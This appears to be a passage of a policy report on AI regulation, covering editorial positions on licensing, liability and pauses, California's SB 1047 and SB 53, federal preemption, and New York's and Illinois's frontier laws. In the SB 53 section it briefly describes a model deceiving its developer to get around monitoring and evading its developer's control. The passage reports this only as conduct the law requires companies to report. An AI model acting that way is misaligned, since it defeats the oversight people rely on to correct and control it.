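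The second argument concerns regulatory capture, a problem that a threshold makes worse. A regulator that oversees half a dozen companies will depend on them for staff, information and advice about what to test for. R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”* argues that agencies covering a single industry run the highest risk of capture, partly because the agency and the industry share an interest in avoiding disruption. The Financial Times article proposed a sensible partial remedy in which government agencies and universities would build up their own expertise. That would be expensive, because they would have to bid against the companies for the same few people.

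Industry capture is a real danger with licences, but companies can capture a voluntary code more easily, since they usually write it themselves. The Economist's October 2023 leader warned that hasty rules could protect the biggest companies, yet it proposed a voluntary code. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024) is more consistent. It rejects licences as impractical and anti-competitive, but still calls for compulsory standards and a dedicated regulator to enforce them. A new company could then enter the market without waiting for permission, but would have to meet the same standards as everyone else.

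Adding a licence to such standards lets the government stop a product before anyone uses it. This matters most when a release can't be undone. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't take back copies of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The case for requiring permission in advance is therefore strongest for powerful open-weight models. Start-ups and university researchers also depend most on these models, so requiring licences for them would harm competition most.

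### Liability, and the comparison with polluting factories

Bloomberg's editors thought existing law already provided much of the regulation AI needed. Companies were subject to liability, consumer protection and other rules, and had "every incentive" to make their products safe. In 2023 the editors wanted governments to fund research into AI's risks and publish good practices, and lawmakers to ensure that companies were transparent, while entrepreneurs carried on with their work.

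Liability, the duty to pay for harm one causes, has advantages over a licence. Nobody has to predict the danger, harmless products face no delay, and the company, which usually knows its product best, decides how to make it safe. In *Anthropic's AI Mythos, all the deals in cybersecurity* (2026), the Journal columnist Holman Jenkins gives what may be an example. He partly credits the fear of lawsuits for Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to withhold its Mythos model from the public because it was so good at finding security flaws in software.

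A company can't pay more in damages than it has. Suppose a company worth $50 billion would earn an extra $1 billion by releasing a model now instead of testing it for another six months. If the untested model has a 1 percent chance of causing $500 billion of damage, the expected damage is $5 billion. But the company can lose at most $50 billion, so its own expected loss is only $500 million, and an early release looks profitable. Economists call such a company judgment-proof. Even Anthropic, which Bloomberg's reporters valued at $965 billion in June 2026, couldn't pay families $1 million for each life lost in a disaster that killed a million people, and after human extinction nobody would be left to sue.

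In April 2023 The Economist reported that some researchers thought AI companies, "like polluting factories", were not aligned with the aims of society. A factory that dumps waste in a river keeps the profit and leaves others to pay for the damage. Economists call this a market failure, and it is the standard argument for regulating even a market that otherwise works well. In a leader in the same issue, The Economist made a weaker version of the point, saying that companies lack the incentive to invest as much in safety research as society would want. It therefore suggested an international body modeled on CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory.

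The comparison leaves out that AI companies don't keep all of the benefits either. If a model helps researchers find a new antibiotic, most of the gain goes to patients, whereas a factory's neighbors get almost nothing from its waste. In the example above, if early release brought the public $10 billion in benefits and not just the company's $1 billion, it would be the right choice despite the risk. So the market-failure argument doesn't show that AI companies always release models too soon. It becomes much stronger as the possible damage grows, because releasing early adds only a few months of benefits, while the damage from a catastrophe can be permanent.

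In April 2023, The Economist said governments should make AI companies disclose how they train, run and monitor their systems, and should require inspections, as in other industries. It thought Britain's light-touch approach was "unlikely to be enough" and the EU's draft law was closest to what was needed, though the law's categories were too elaborate. It said these requirements were needed for "more mundane reasons than saving humanity", such as bias, privacy and intellectual property.

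Disclosure is inexpensive and puts little burden on newcomers. It also produces the evidence a government would need before imposing stricter rules. The editors said they would consider a dedicated regulator, or treaties like those on nuclear weapons, if plausible evidence of existential risk emerged. But disclosure reduces danger only if someone can act on what the company reveals. If inspectors learn that a model can design a virus but have no power to delay the model's release, they can do little more than publish the fact.

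### What changed between 2023 and Mythos

The Economist first changed its position within six months. In April its editors wrote that the time to start building the foundations of regulation was "now". In an October leader, probably also by its editors, it told governments not to rush and said it preferred a voluntary code. It did not explain the change in either leader. The closest thing to an explanation is its Business report from the summit week on how hard it was to test models for danger. This shift toward caution about rules came before OpenAI's board crisis.

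On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman, who was back in charge within days. The crisis mattered to the argument about rules because OpenAI had presented its board as a kind of internal regulator, free to put safety ahead of profit. The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say* reported that the nonprofit arrangement suddenly looked "rather less attractive". The episode could equally be read as a case for ordinary boards that answer to investors, or as evidence that no private board can hold back a valuable company and governments will have to do it. Neither conclusion appears in the known editorials of the four outlets, but their archives may contain more on the subject.

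By 2025 the warnings were about the speed of AI development. A briefing in The Economist that year reported that laboratories were in too much of a hurry to worry about safety, but as a piece of reporting it didn't commit the editors to a remedy. The Financial Times' *It is time AI started to play by the rules*, also from 2025, went further in its headline. It argued that the risks had grown since September 2024 because the Chinese developer DeepSeek had shown that powerful models can be cheap to make, new models could work through complex problems, and companies were building agents to carry out tasks with little supervision. The paper's Chinese edition shows no byline for the article, which may be a column, so it can't be counted as the paper's position.

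One of The Economist's reasons for staying calm in 2023 was that people could deny a rogue AI the money and computing power it would need. The point about agents weakens that reason, because a company that deploys an agent gives it some of both from the start.

In February 2026, two editorial boards wrote about a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic had signed a contract worth up to $200 million the previous July, and then refused to let the military use its model for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Bloomberg's editorial *Anthropic and the Pentagon Need Real Alignment on AI* (2026) called the dispute a preview of "strange quandaries to come". On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop dealing with the company. The Wall Street Journal's board called this a "needless display of brute punishment" the same day, according to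 Raw Story's *'Needless display of brute punishment'* (2026).

The dispute bears on licensing, though neither editorial is about it. A government that will punish a company over the terms of a contract might also use its power over licenses to punish companies it dislikes. This differs from the argument about capture, in which the regulator is too friendly with the companies. The same agency can have both problems if it favors some companies and punishes others.

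### The Economist after Mythos

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced its Mythos model and gave it to around 50 large companies so that they could repair their software before criminals acquired similar tools. The Economist's report *Mythical monster* (2026) noted that OpenAI had declared a much weaker model, GPT-2, too dangerous to release in 2019, and that its eventual release had done no great harm. The Economist's leader of 16 April, *America wakes up to AI's dangerous power* (2026), nevertheless said that a laissez-faire approach was "no longer politically tenable or strategically wise".

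This is the clearest turning point at any of the four outlets, though it took the editors partly back to their position of April 2023. One main reason was national security, since in the wrong hands Mythos could threaten banks and hospitals. The other was a public backlash. Seven in ten Americans thought that AI would hurt job opportunities, and attackers had twice targeted Altman's house. The editors feared that the backlash could lead to overregulation, and the probable Financial Times editorial had made a similar argument in 2023. The security argument is the better one, because controls on hacking tools would do little for a voter who is afraid of losing a job, a problem for which the editors said "no one yet has good answers".

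The editors considered a two-stage scheme. Trusted users would get a powerful new model first. Before the company could sell it widely, the government could demand a certificate from an industry-led body that had tested it for different uses. This is a form of licensing, even though the government wouldn't do the testing. The editors saw that the scheme would be quick to set up and would make it harder for Chinese companies to copy the best models.

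The editors also listed "grave problems" with limited release. It would reduce competition and strengthen the established companies, which could charge the few permitted users more. Companies without access would have to hope for the best while those with access secured themselves. The opportunities for lobbying would be "immense", under an administration the editors considered the most openly corrupt in modern American politics. They wrote that the scheme could be only half the solution, and that safety would eventually need international cooperation, starting with China.

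The first of these problems already applied to Anthropic's voluntary restriction of Mythos, which gave some companies an advantage over their rivals. Start-ups can therefore face a barrier even without a licensing law. A law could at least require companies to choose the first users by published criteria.

The leader mentions "AI-induced chaos" but not extinction. In a letter to the editor, *AI and the associated risks are challenging policymakers to develop regulations quickly*, David Krueger (2026), who researches AI at the University of Montreal, asked why it left out a risk the newspaper had acknowledged before. He wrote that most experts see a 5 to 10 percent chance of extinction or another catastrophe. The survey The Economist had cited doesn't quite support him, since a median of 5 percent means that half of the respondents gave that number or a lower one. His complaint is still fair.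 In 2023 the editors said that evidence of existential risk would justify treaties. In 2026 they asked for international cooperation because of hacking and other misuse, without saying whether their view of extinction had changed.

Bloomberg's editors responded on 24 April with *Mythos Boosts the Risk of White House-Anthropic Spat* (2026). They praised Anthropic for withholding the model, briefing the government and helping other companies to fix the flaws it had found, which they called a "public-spirited process". That fits their view in 2023 that companies have good reasons to be careful. But Anthropic is only one example, and it advertises its caution, while the case for a rule depends on what the least careful company with a similar model would do.

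### Licensing without a law

For a few weeks the White House seemed to be moving toward official vetting of new models. Trump then withdrew one executive order without signing it and on 2 June signed a weaker one. The signed order set up a voluntary framework and required neither licences nor clearance before release, according to *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) by the American law firm Skadden. In *The White House Unblocks AI Development* (2026), a guest essay in The Wall Street Journal, the physicist Steven Koonin thought the signed order better than the withdrawn version but still based on a "dangerous confusion".

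Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Fable 5, a version of Mythos with added safeguards that Anthropic had just released to the public. The order covered only foreigners, but Anthropic decided it could comply only by shutting the model off for everyone. It restored access on 1 July, after nineteen days. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) concluded that the United States had no clear, public process for restricting a privately developed model. The administration also appeared to press OpenAI to limit access to a model called Sol. The Economist's *Donald Trump’s AI regime is opaque, unpredictable — and unsustainable* said that mandatory licensing was, in practice, "exactly what now exists".

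The Economist's *America should not imprison frontier AI*, from early July, appears to be a leader, although The Nightly, the Australian site that republished it, gives no section label. It accepts that the government will keep licensing releases and calls for an orderly process. Elected politicians would decide how much risk to tolerate and then step back. Industry bodies would evaluate the models under government supervision, as they do in finance and electric power, and trusted institutions would get each model before the public did.

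American stockbrokers have an industry body that writes and enforces rules under a federal agency. But it oversees thousands of firms, so no single firm can easily control it. Only a handful of companies make frontier AI, and they would supply much of the expertise for any body that judged them. The editors warned in April that a scheme like this invites lobbying and outsize profits. The July article suggests including research groups and foreign institutes, which would help, but it doesn't specify who would have the deciding vote.

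The article also gives a new reason not to hold models back for long. Societies adapt best when AI improves gradually, it says, and if regulators "bottled up" several generations of models, the eventual release would come as a shock. This is a good argument against a slow licensing office that lets companies keep training while their finished models wait. It is a weaker argument against a pause in training, because then there would be fewer finished models to release at the end. (Chips and methods would still improve in the meantime, so progress might be unusually fast once training resumed.)

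Competition with China is a recurring theme in these editorials. In 2023 Bloomberg's editors credited America's lead to its refusal to regulate in advance. In April 2026 The Economist's editors wrote that "regulatory overkill would ensure that China wins the AI race". But The Economist had reported in a leader of April 2023 that China required companies to register AI products and pass a security review before release, and by July 2026 it put China's best models only months behind America's. Chinese reviews are largely about politics, so they aren't the same as a safety licence, but they show that a country can require approval before release and still catch up quickly.

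The Economist's other claims about China partly support licensing. Chinese companies improve their models by distillation, training them on the outputs of stronger American ones. A model that only vetted users can reach is harder to copy, so a staggered release slows the Chinese companies too. The Economist thought in July that this and China's shortage of chips would gain America months, or a year at most. A few months is long enough to repair a lot of software before hackers get a tool like Mythos, but far too short to work out how to control a superintelligence. The April leader's call for cooperation with China matters more for that problem than any American licence.

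### The Journal's board and the record by year

The Wall Street Journal's opposition to the punishment of Anthropic doesn't show what its board thinks of a pause, licensing or mandatory rules, because people with almost any view of AI safety could support a company's freedom to refuse a government contract. The signed articles in its opinion pages don't represent the board's views, and they disagree with one another. They include pieces by Koonin, by Bernie Sanders, who wanted to halt the building of data centers, and by the columnist Peggy Noonan, who thought in *A Six-Month AI Pause?* that six months was too short.

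In the table, "not known" means that no editorial stating a position is known here, which isn't the same as silence.

| Outlet and date | Pause | Licensing | Mandatory safety rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist, April 2023 | Against | Not yet; perhaps a dedicated regulator later | For disclosure and inspections |
| The Economist (probable), October 2023 | Not known | Not known | Later, after more study |
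| The Economist, April 2026 | Not discussed | Sees promise and "grave problems" in certification before wide release | Government should intervene, details unsettled |
| The Economist (probable), July 2026 | Against holding finished models back for long | Accepts it if formal and run by industry bodies | For evaluation before wide release |
| Financial Times (probable), May 2023 | Pointless without clearer governance | For life-and-death uses, not for frontier models as such | For |
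| Bloomberg, April 2023 | Against | Opposes regulating in advance | Transparency and consumer protection |
| Bloomberg, February and April 2026 | Not known | Not known | Not known; praises Anthropic's voluntary steps |
| The Wall Street Journal, February 2026 | Not known | Not known | Not known |

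## California's frontier AI bills and the editorial boards

In 2024, American editors had a specific bill to judge, California's SB 1047. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February, and both houses of the legislature passed it in late August. It would have set mandatory safety rules for the largest models, without creating a licensing system. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, a lighter bill also by Wiener.

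The first bill attracted so much lobbying that Newsom said it "had created its own weather system", according to a column in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine. Much of the argument was about what the bill would require.

### What SB 1047 would have required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (a hundred trillion trillion) and more than $100 million worth of computing. A company that adapted someone else's covered model counted as the developer of a new one only if the extra training took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million.

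Before training began, the developer had to secure the model against theft and be able to shut it down completely. It also had to publish a safety plan, with trade secrets removed, explaining how it would test for danger and when it would order a shutdown. Before release, it had to run the tests, record them in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and add safeguards. The developer could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of "critical harm" remained. From 2026, it would also have needed a yearly independent audit.

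The bill listed four kinds of critical harm:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that causes mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage;
- harm on the same scale by a model acting with little human supervision, in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it;
- other harms of comparable severity.

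The third kind comes closest to the runaway system that Yudkowsky warned about. Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count.

The attorney general could sue over violations. If a violation caused injury, damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30 percent for a later violation. For a model trained with $200 million of computing, the maximum would be $20 million for the first violation and $60 million for a later one. Courts could also award damages. But developers only had to take reasonable care, the usual standard in negligence cases, so the bill did not make them liable for every disaster involving their models.

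### The Los Angeles Times in favor

The Los Angeles Times' unsigned editorial *Why California should lead on AI regulation* appeared on 22 August 2024, six days before the Assembly's last vote on SB 1047. It called the bill "an important first step in responsible AI development".

The board would have preferred national rules, which would avoid a patchwork of state laws. But Congress had failed for years to pass bills on data privacy and children's safety online, and House Republicans had already said they would not support new AI regulation. California had gone first on net neutrality, privacy and online safety for children. The board thought the state should do so again, both to pressure Congress and to have a backstop in the meantime. It also noted that technology leaders tended to welcome regulation in public and then lobby against each actual proposal.

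Eight of California's members of Congress had urged Newsom to veto SB 1047 if it passed. They complained of a "misplaced emphasis on hypothetical risks" and wanted lawmakers to focus on harms such as deepfakes in election advertisements, much as Nature's editors had argued the summer before. The board replied that good bills against present misuse do not remove the need to prevent future harm. The legislature's record supports the board. It passed SB 1047 in the same session as its bills on more immediate harms, and Newsom signed more than a dozen of those in the month before his veto.

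The editorial's comparison with social media is less persuasive. Lawmakers were still trying to limit damage from social media they might have prevented by acting earlier. That is a reason to regulate AI early, but it doesn't show that this bill was the right way to do it.

The board described the bill's main provisions correctly, including safety testing, whistleblower protections and lawsuits by the attorney general. It made one clear mistake compared with the final text, which the legislature passed a week later. It said the bill would "create CalCompute", a public computing cluster for start-ups and academics, but the bill only set up a group to write a plan for the cluster, and even that depended on funding from the legislature. Supporters often made this mistake. A California State Senate press release on Wiener's site later said that SB 53 would create CalCompute, though SB 53 also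 provided only for a plan.

The board also wrote that the bill aimed to prevent catastrophic damage "if AI systems are abused". That phrase covers people who use a model to build a weapon or attack a power grid, but not harm by a model acting largely on its own. Nothing in the editorial indicated that the bill also dealt with a loss of human control.

The editorial never mentioned the $100 million threshold, although that was the best answer to readers who worried about small companies. It also reported, without answering, the industry's complaint that the bill would discourage developers from sharing models by making them liable for what users do. The bill partly addressed this by holding a developer responsible only if its model had caused or "materially enabled" the harm. But the complaint has some merit for open-weight models, whose developers can't monitor what users do.

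The text was also muddled on this point, counting a lightly retrained copy of a model as a version of the original only if the retraining had cost more than $10 million. Read literally, the text left out cheap changes that might remove a model's safeguards. This was probably a drafting error, since other clauses required developers to test for the risks of later modifications.

The Los Angeles Times' news report on the veto, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), listed the paper's own editorial board among the bill's supporters, alongside Elon Musk and the Center for AI Safety. Meta, OpenAI and Representative Nancy Pelosi opposed the bill.

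### The case against, checked against the bill

The Southern California News Group, which owns The Orange County Register and about ten other dailies, seems to have taken the opposite view. This report's only source for the group's editorial is Greenhut's column *Newsom Intelligently Wields Veto Pen*. Greenhut wrote that the editors thought the AI bills Newsom did sign dealt with actual problems "rather than imaginary ones". This suggests that they thought SB 1047 dealt with imaginary problems, but Greenhut was paraphrasing and did not give their full verdict or their reasons.

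Steven Greenhut works for the R Street Institute, the free-market think tank that also opposed licensing. He published his column in The American Spectator, a conservative magazine, soon after the veto. It is a signed column and doesn't represent an editorial board's position. Some of its specific claims about the bill are correct. The bill would have "created another bureaucracy", as he says, in the form of a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. He also quotes the shutdown requirement accurately.

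Two of Greenhut's other claims are wrong or exaggerated. He writes that the bill would have had the state dictate how companies develop models "instead of trying to protect the public from the misuse" of AI. But misuse was central to the bill, and its list of critical harms began with weapons and cyberattacks. The bill also did not prescribe how to design a model. Each developer would have written its own safety plan, though the bill set requirements for the plan's contents that would have applied before training started. Greenhut's objection would have been stronger if he had limited it to that timing.

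He also doubted that any of the regulators would have enough expertise, citing as evidence Assembly member Jim Wood's admission that he knew "very little" about AI. Wood's remark is not evidence of this, because legislators would not have run the system. Seven of the board's nine seats were for people with relevant backgrounds, including specialists in weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety, though the regulators might still have lacked expertise.

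More broadly, Greenhut follows his colleague Adam Thierer in arguing that governments should regulate what AI systems do, not their underlying capabilities. That approach suits an unfair hiring tool, whose harm people can notice and correct, but not a model that helps someone start an epidemic. Greenhut quotes technology groups that called such harms "theoretical", as they were in 2024. By April 2026, the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos had persuaded The Economist's editors that at least one of the dangers listed in the bill needed government attention.

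Other opponents misdescribed the bill more seriously. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), published two days before the veto, says that they misstated how confident developers had to be about safety, who the bill covered, what counted as perjury and how far the "kill switch" requirement extended. The final text required a developer to be able to shut down the copies it controlled, but not a copy that a university had downloaded. A column in the libertarian magazine Reason compared the bill to an attempt to take control of AI before it became self-aware, as in the film *Terminator*. The bill doesn't mention self-awareness, and its clause on autonomous systems depends on what a model does and how much damage results.

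Descriptions like these may have affected public opinion. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, ran a poll telling people that the bill could make small start-ups pay "tens of millions of dollars in fines", and found 28 percent in support and 46 percent opposed. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which favors regulation, described the bill in terms of safety tests and liability for catastrophic harm, and found about 70 percent in support. The Chamber's wording was more misleading, because a first fine of $20 million would have required a training run that cost $200 million, far beyond most small start-ups. But both results suggest that most respondents had no firm opinion until a pollster described the bill to them.

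TIME published essays for and against SB 1047 without taking a side itself. The essay in favor was by Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, one of the bill's sponsors. Two days later, the guest essay *The Problem With California's SB 1047* (2024) said enacting the bill would be "a grave mistake".

### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected to the bill's design but agreed that there was a problem to solve. He agreed with Wiener that California shouldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and accepted that a California-only law might be justified if Congress did nothing. So, unlike Greenhut, he didn't think the fears behind the bill were far-fetched.

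His main complaint was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. Smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, he wrote, and the public might feel safer than it was. The bill did have this weakness, because a state agency could have changed the computing threshold each year from 2027 but not the $100 million minimum. If computing prices halved, a $120 million training run would cost $60 million and escape the rules, though the resulting model would be no less dangerous. But this is a reason to cover more models, and the veto left the large ones uncovered too.

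He also complained that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" and ignored whether anyone used a model in risky settings or for critical decisions. The first complaint is misleading, because a developer would have tested the model as a whole, not each use of it. The second makes sense for software that decides who gets a loan, but a general-purpose model that helps with homework can also help someone make a virus. For the harms the bill covered, a model's abilities are a better guide to danger than the product it comes in.

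Ten days before the veto, the Los Angeles Times (2024) printed a guest essay by Herbert Lin, a security scholar at Stanford. Lin thought the industry's objections were serious and might justify further amendments, but he wanted Newsom to approve the bill anyway. He argued that a veto would signal that no regulation of AI was acceptable, probably until a catastrophe happened. That prediction was too pessimistic, since Newsom signed SB 53 a year later though no catastrophe had happened. Lin also made the bill sound slightly weaker than it was by saying that companies would face penalties if catastrophic events happened, when an imminent threat to public safety would have been enough.

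The Financial Times published an editorial on the bill, but the only source for it here is a reply, the Center for AI Policy's *Letter to the Editors of the Financial Times Re* (2024). The letter, dated 15 October, quotes the editors as preferring federal safety rules. The Center, which campaigned for AI regulation, agreed but said that states couldn't wait for Congress. The quotation doesn't show whether the Financial Times approved of the veto, since the Los Angeles Times board had also preferred federal rules and still backed the state bill.

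### What SB 53 kept and dropped

After the veto, Newsom brought together a group of AI experts, whose recommendations became the basis for SB 53. The public broadcaster KQED ran the headline *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. The governor's office promised both more innovation and more safety in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025).

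The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, an explainer, describes the law's duties as ones of disclosure and transparency. A company must tell the public and the state how it handles catastrophic risk, but the law leaves most decisions about how to handle it to the company. The official text, which appears in full in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), differs from the vetoed bill in nearly every major duty:

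| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only for companies with revenue above $500 million |
| Safety plan | Published; must meet a standard of reasonable care | Published; the company must follow its own plan |
| Dangerous models | No release if there is an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban; the company must publish a summary of its risk assessments |
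| Shutdown capability | Required | Not required |
| Yearly outside audit | Required from 2026 | Not required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
| Whistleblowers | All employees, and some contractors and advisers | Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Penalties | Up to 10 percent of training cost, 30 percent for repeat violations, plus damages | Up to $1 million per violation |

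The bills also differ on what counts as an incident. SB 1047 would have required developers to report the theft of a covered model if the theft demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Under SB 53, a stolen model counts as a critical safety incident only once the theft has led to death or injury, when a report may be too late to prevent much harm. SB 53 also requires companies to report a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, provided the deception happens outside a test and materially increases the risk of catastrophe.

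SB 53 is more explicit than the earlier bill about losing control of AI. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model "evading the control" of its developer or user and contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also regularly send the state summaries of risks from models they use internally, so a company can't avoid all scrutiny by not releasing its strongest model.

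The Economist asked for disclosure and inspections in April 2023. SB 53 requires disclosure but not inspections. The state can fine a company that breaks its own safety plan, but the law sets no minimum level of safety for that plan, so a company can comply more easily by promising less. Publication may still improve weak plans, because rivals, customers and journalists can compare them, and the ban on materially false statements gives readers some reason to trust what the plans say.

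Newsom's stated reasons for vetoing SB 1047 only partly explain why he signed SB 53. SB 53 uses the same computing threshold and adds a revenue threshold, so it still concentrates on large developers. It is also harder to adapt, because a state department can only recommend that the legislature change the computing threshold, whereas SB 1047 would have let an agency change it directly. The expert group did give him more of the evidence he had asked for, and a badly drawn threshold does less damage when the main duty is to publish documents. But the clearest difference is that SB 53 requires much less of the companies than Wiener's first bill, which KQED called "target No. 1 for Silicon Valley lobbyists".

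### Editorial boards between the two bills

Newsom changed his answer when the bill changed, but Greenhut still opposed state regulation of AI in *Newsom Goes Easy on AI — for Now*, a later American Spectator column on the governor's decisions. He compared supporters of regulation to Luddites and regretted that the US Senate had failed to pass a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules.

No editorial on SB 53 has turned up, so it is unknown whether any editorial board changed position. It is also unknown what the San Francisco Chronicle, The Mercury News, The Sacramento Bee, The San Diego Union-Tribune, The Wall Street Journal, The Washington Post and Bloomberg thought of either bill. Greenhut wrote that the Post had portrayed the veto as "a major win for tech companies", but he was describing its coverage, not an editorial. The Los Angeles Times board's reasons in 2024 would also have supported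 SB 53, since Congress had still not acted, but this is an inference, and the board soon changed.

In October 2024, two months after the editorial on SB 1047, the Los Angeles Times's editorials editor, Mariel Garza, resigned because the paper's owner had blocked the editorial board's endorsement of Kamala Harris. Two other board members, Robert Greene and Karin Klein, soon followed. By the time SB 53 became law, The Washington Post's opinion editor had left and The New York Times had decided to publish fewer editorials. Shared ownership also reduces the number of independent judgments, since one editorial by the Southern California News Group can run in several of its papers.

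## Federal preemption and the laws of New York and Illinois

In 2025, while Scott Wiener was working to pass SB 53 in California's legislature, Republicans in Congress tried to stop every state from enforcing AI laws. They wanted federal preemption, in which a national law or policy overrides state laws. Most of the argument concerned deepfakes, consumer protection and the cost of complying with many laws at once. But the outcome would also determine whether states could keep laws on catastrophic risk, and Congress had passed none of its own.

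### The moratorium and later attempts

The House Energy and Commerce Committee made the first attempt at preemption in May 2025. The privacy professionals' association IAPP quoted the proposal in *US House committee seeks moratorium on state AI rules*. The proposal would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing any law regulating AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems". The committee offered no federal rules in their place. Republicans put the moratorium in President Trump's tax and spending bill, which needed only a simple majority in the Senate. A Senate version of 5 June tied the moratorium to $500 million in new broadband money, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*.

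The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the National Small Business Association supported the moratorium because they wanted consistent rules across the country. *AI Regulation and Federalism*, from the GW Regulatory Studies Center, lists 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general among the opponents. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, agreed on a compromise with Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, then backed out. She and Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington state, moved to delete the moratorium, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to do so on 1 July.

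The 99–1 vote exaggerates the opposition to the moratorium. Cruz himself voted to delete it after his compromise collapsed, and the vote came during a 27-hour budget session described in Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*. The vote also wasn't about catastrophic risk. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Cantwell defended state laws on robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars.

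In November 2025, Trump said that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard". On November 20, congressional Republicans tried to add preemption to the annual defense bill. *AI Federalism* (Bullock, 2025) compared this late move with the failed moratorium. Thirty-six attorneys general from both parties objected, according to The Daily World, a newspaper in Washington state. The attempt to add preemption to the defense bill also failed.

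On 11 December Trump signed an executive order against what he called a "patchwork" of state rules (Arroyo, 2025, *Trump Signs Executive Order to Preempt State AI Laws*). He told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the commerce secretary to publish an evaluation of laws that conflicted with his policy. States with such laws also risked losing federal money (Economic Policy Institute, *Executive Order to challenge or deter state laws*). Lawyers at the firm Fenwick noted exceptions for laws about children and about state governments' own use of AI (Hayes, Schenck and colleagues, 2025, *White House Executive Order Creates National AI Policy, Overriding States*). The order made no such exception for laws on catastrophic risk.

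But a president can't cancel a state law by order. The Brennan Center's *Trump's AI Order Is More Bark than Bite* (2025) points out that neither the Constitution nor Congress has given him that power. The new task force would have to persuade a court that a state law breached the Constitution or an existing federal statute. Until it won a case, the order could work only by making states afraid of lawsuits and lost funds. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's frontier AI law eight days after the order.

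On 20 March 2026 the White House published a framework that asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens" and to set a light national standard. A guest column on ArcaMax, a syndication site, quotes this language with approval. In June two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte of California and the Democrat Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would override state AI laws for three years and write existing federal AI programs into law (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). This was a change from 2025, because the states would get some federal framework in exchange. A safety group still thought the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Washington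 Legal Foundation, a pro-business legal group, wrote that preemption would need bipartisan compromise (WLF, 2026).

By early December 2026 Congress had still not overridden the state laws. Democrats won both chambers in November and will take control in January. Smith and two colleagues (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect the patchwork of state laws to continue but think a federal standard is possible. Juan Londono of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, pointed out that any strict bill would also have to survive Trump's veto, which takes two-thirds of both chambers to override (Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*). Democrats have little reason to give up state laws for weak federal duties, and Trump has shown little interest in strong ones, so the most likely outcome for now is no federal law. The Electronic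 Privacy Information Center, which has fought every preemption move since December 2025, was still arguing in late November that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

### What New York and Illinois require

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Hochul negotiated changes before signing it on 19 December (Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*). The legislature's version barred companies from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as SB 1047 would have. Changes in a January 2026 follow-up bill would largely align the act with SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption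 Debate* (2025). Within months, New York moved from banning dangerous releases to requiring disclosure, a change that took California another year after the veto of SB 1047.

From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. A first violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, as The Paypers, a payments news site, reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). According to Hochul's signing statement, a new state office will receive the reports. If someone unconnected to the developer has modified a model, the developer may explain in its report what it doesn't know about the incident. This partly answers a complaint about SB 1047 that makers of open-weight models can't monitor what users do with them.

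Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, takes effect at the same time. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the California and New York laws because all three deal with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. Illinois is also the first state to require large developers to have an independent audit every year, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). California's SB 1047 would have required such audits, but it did not become law.

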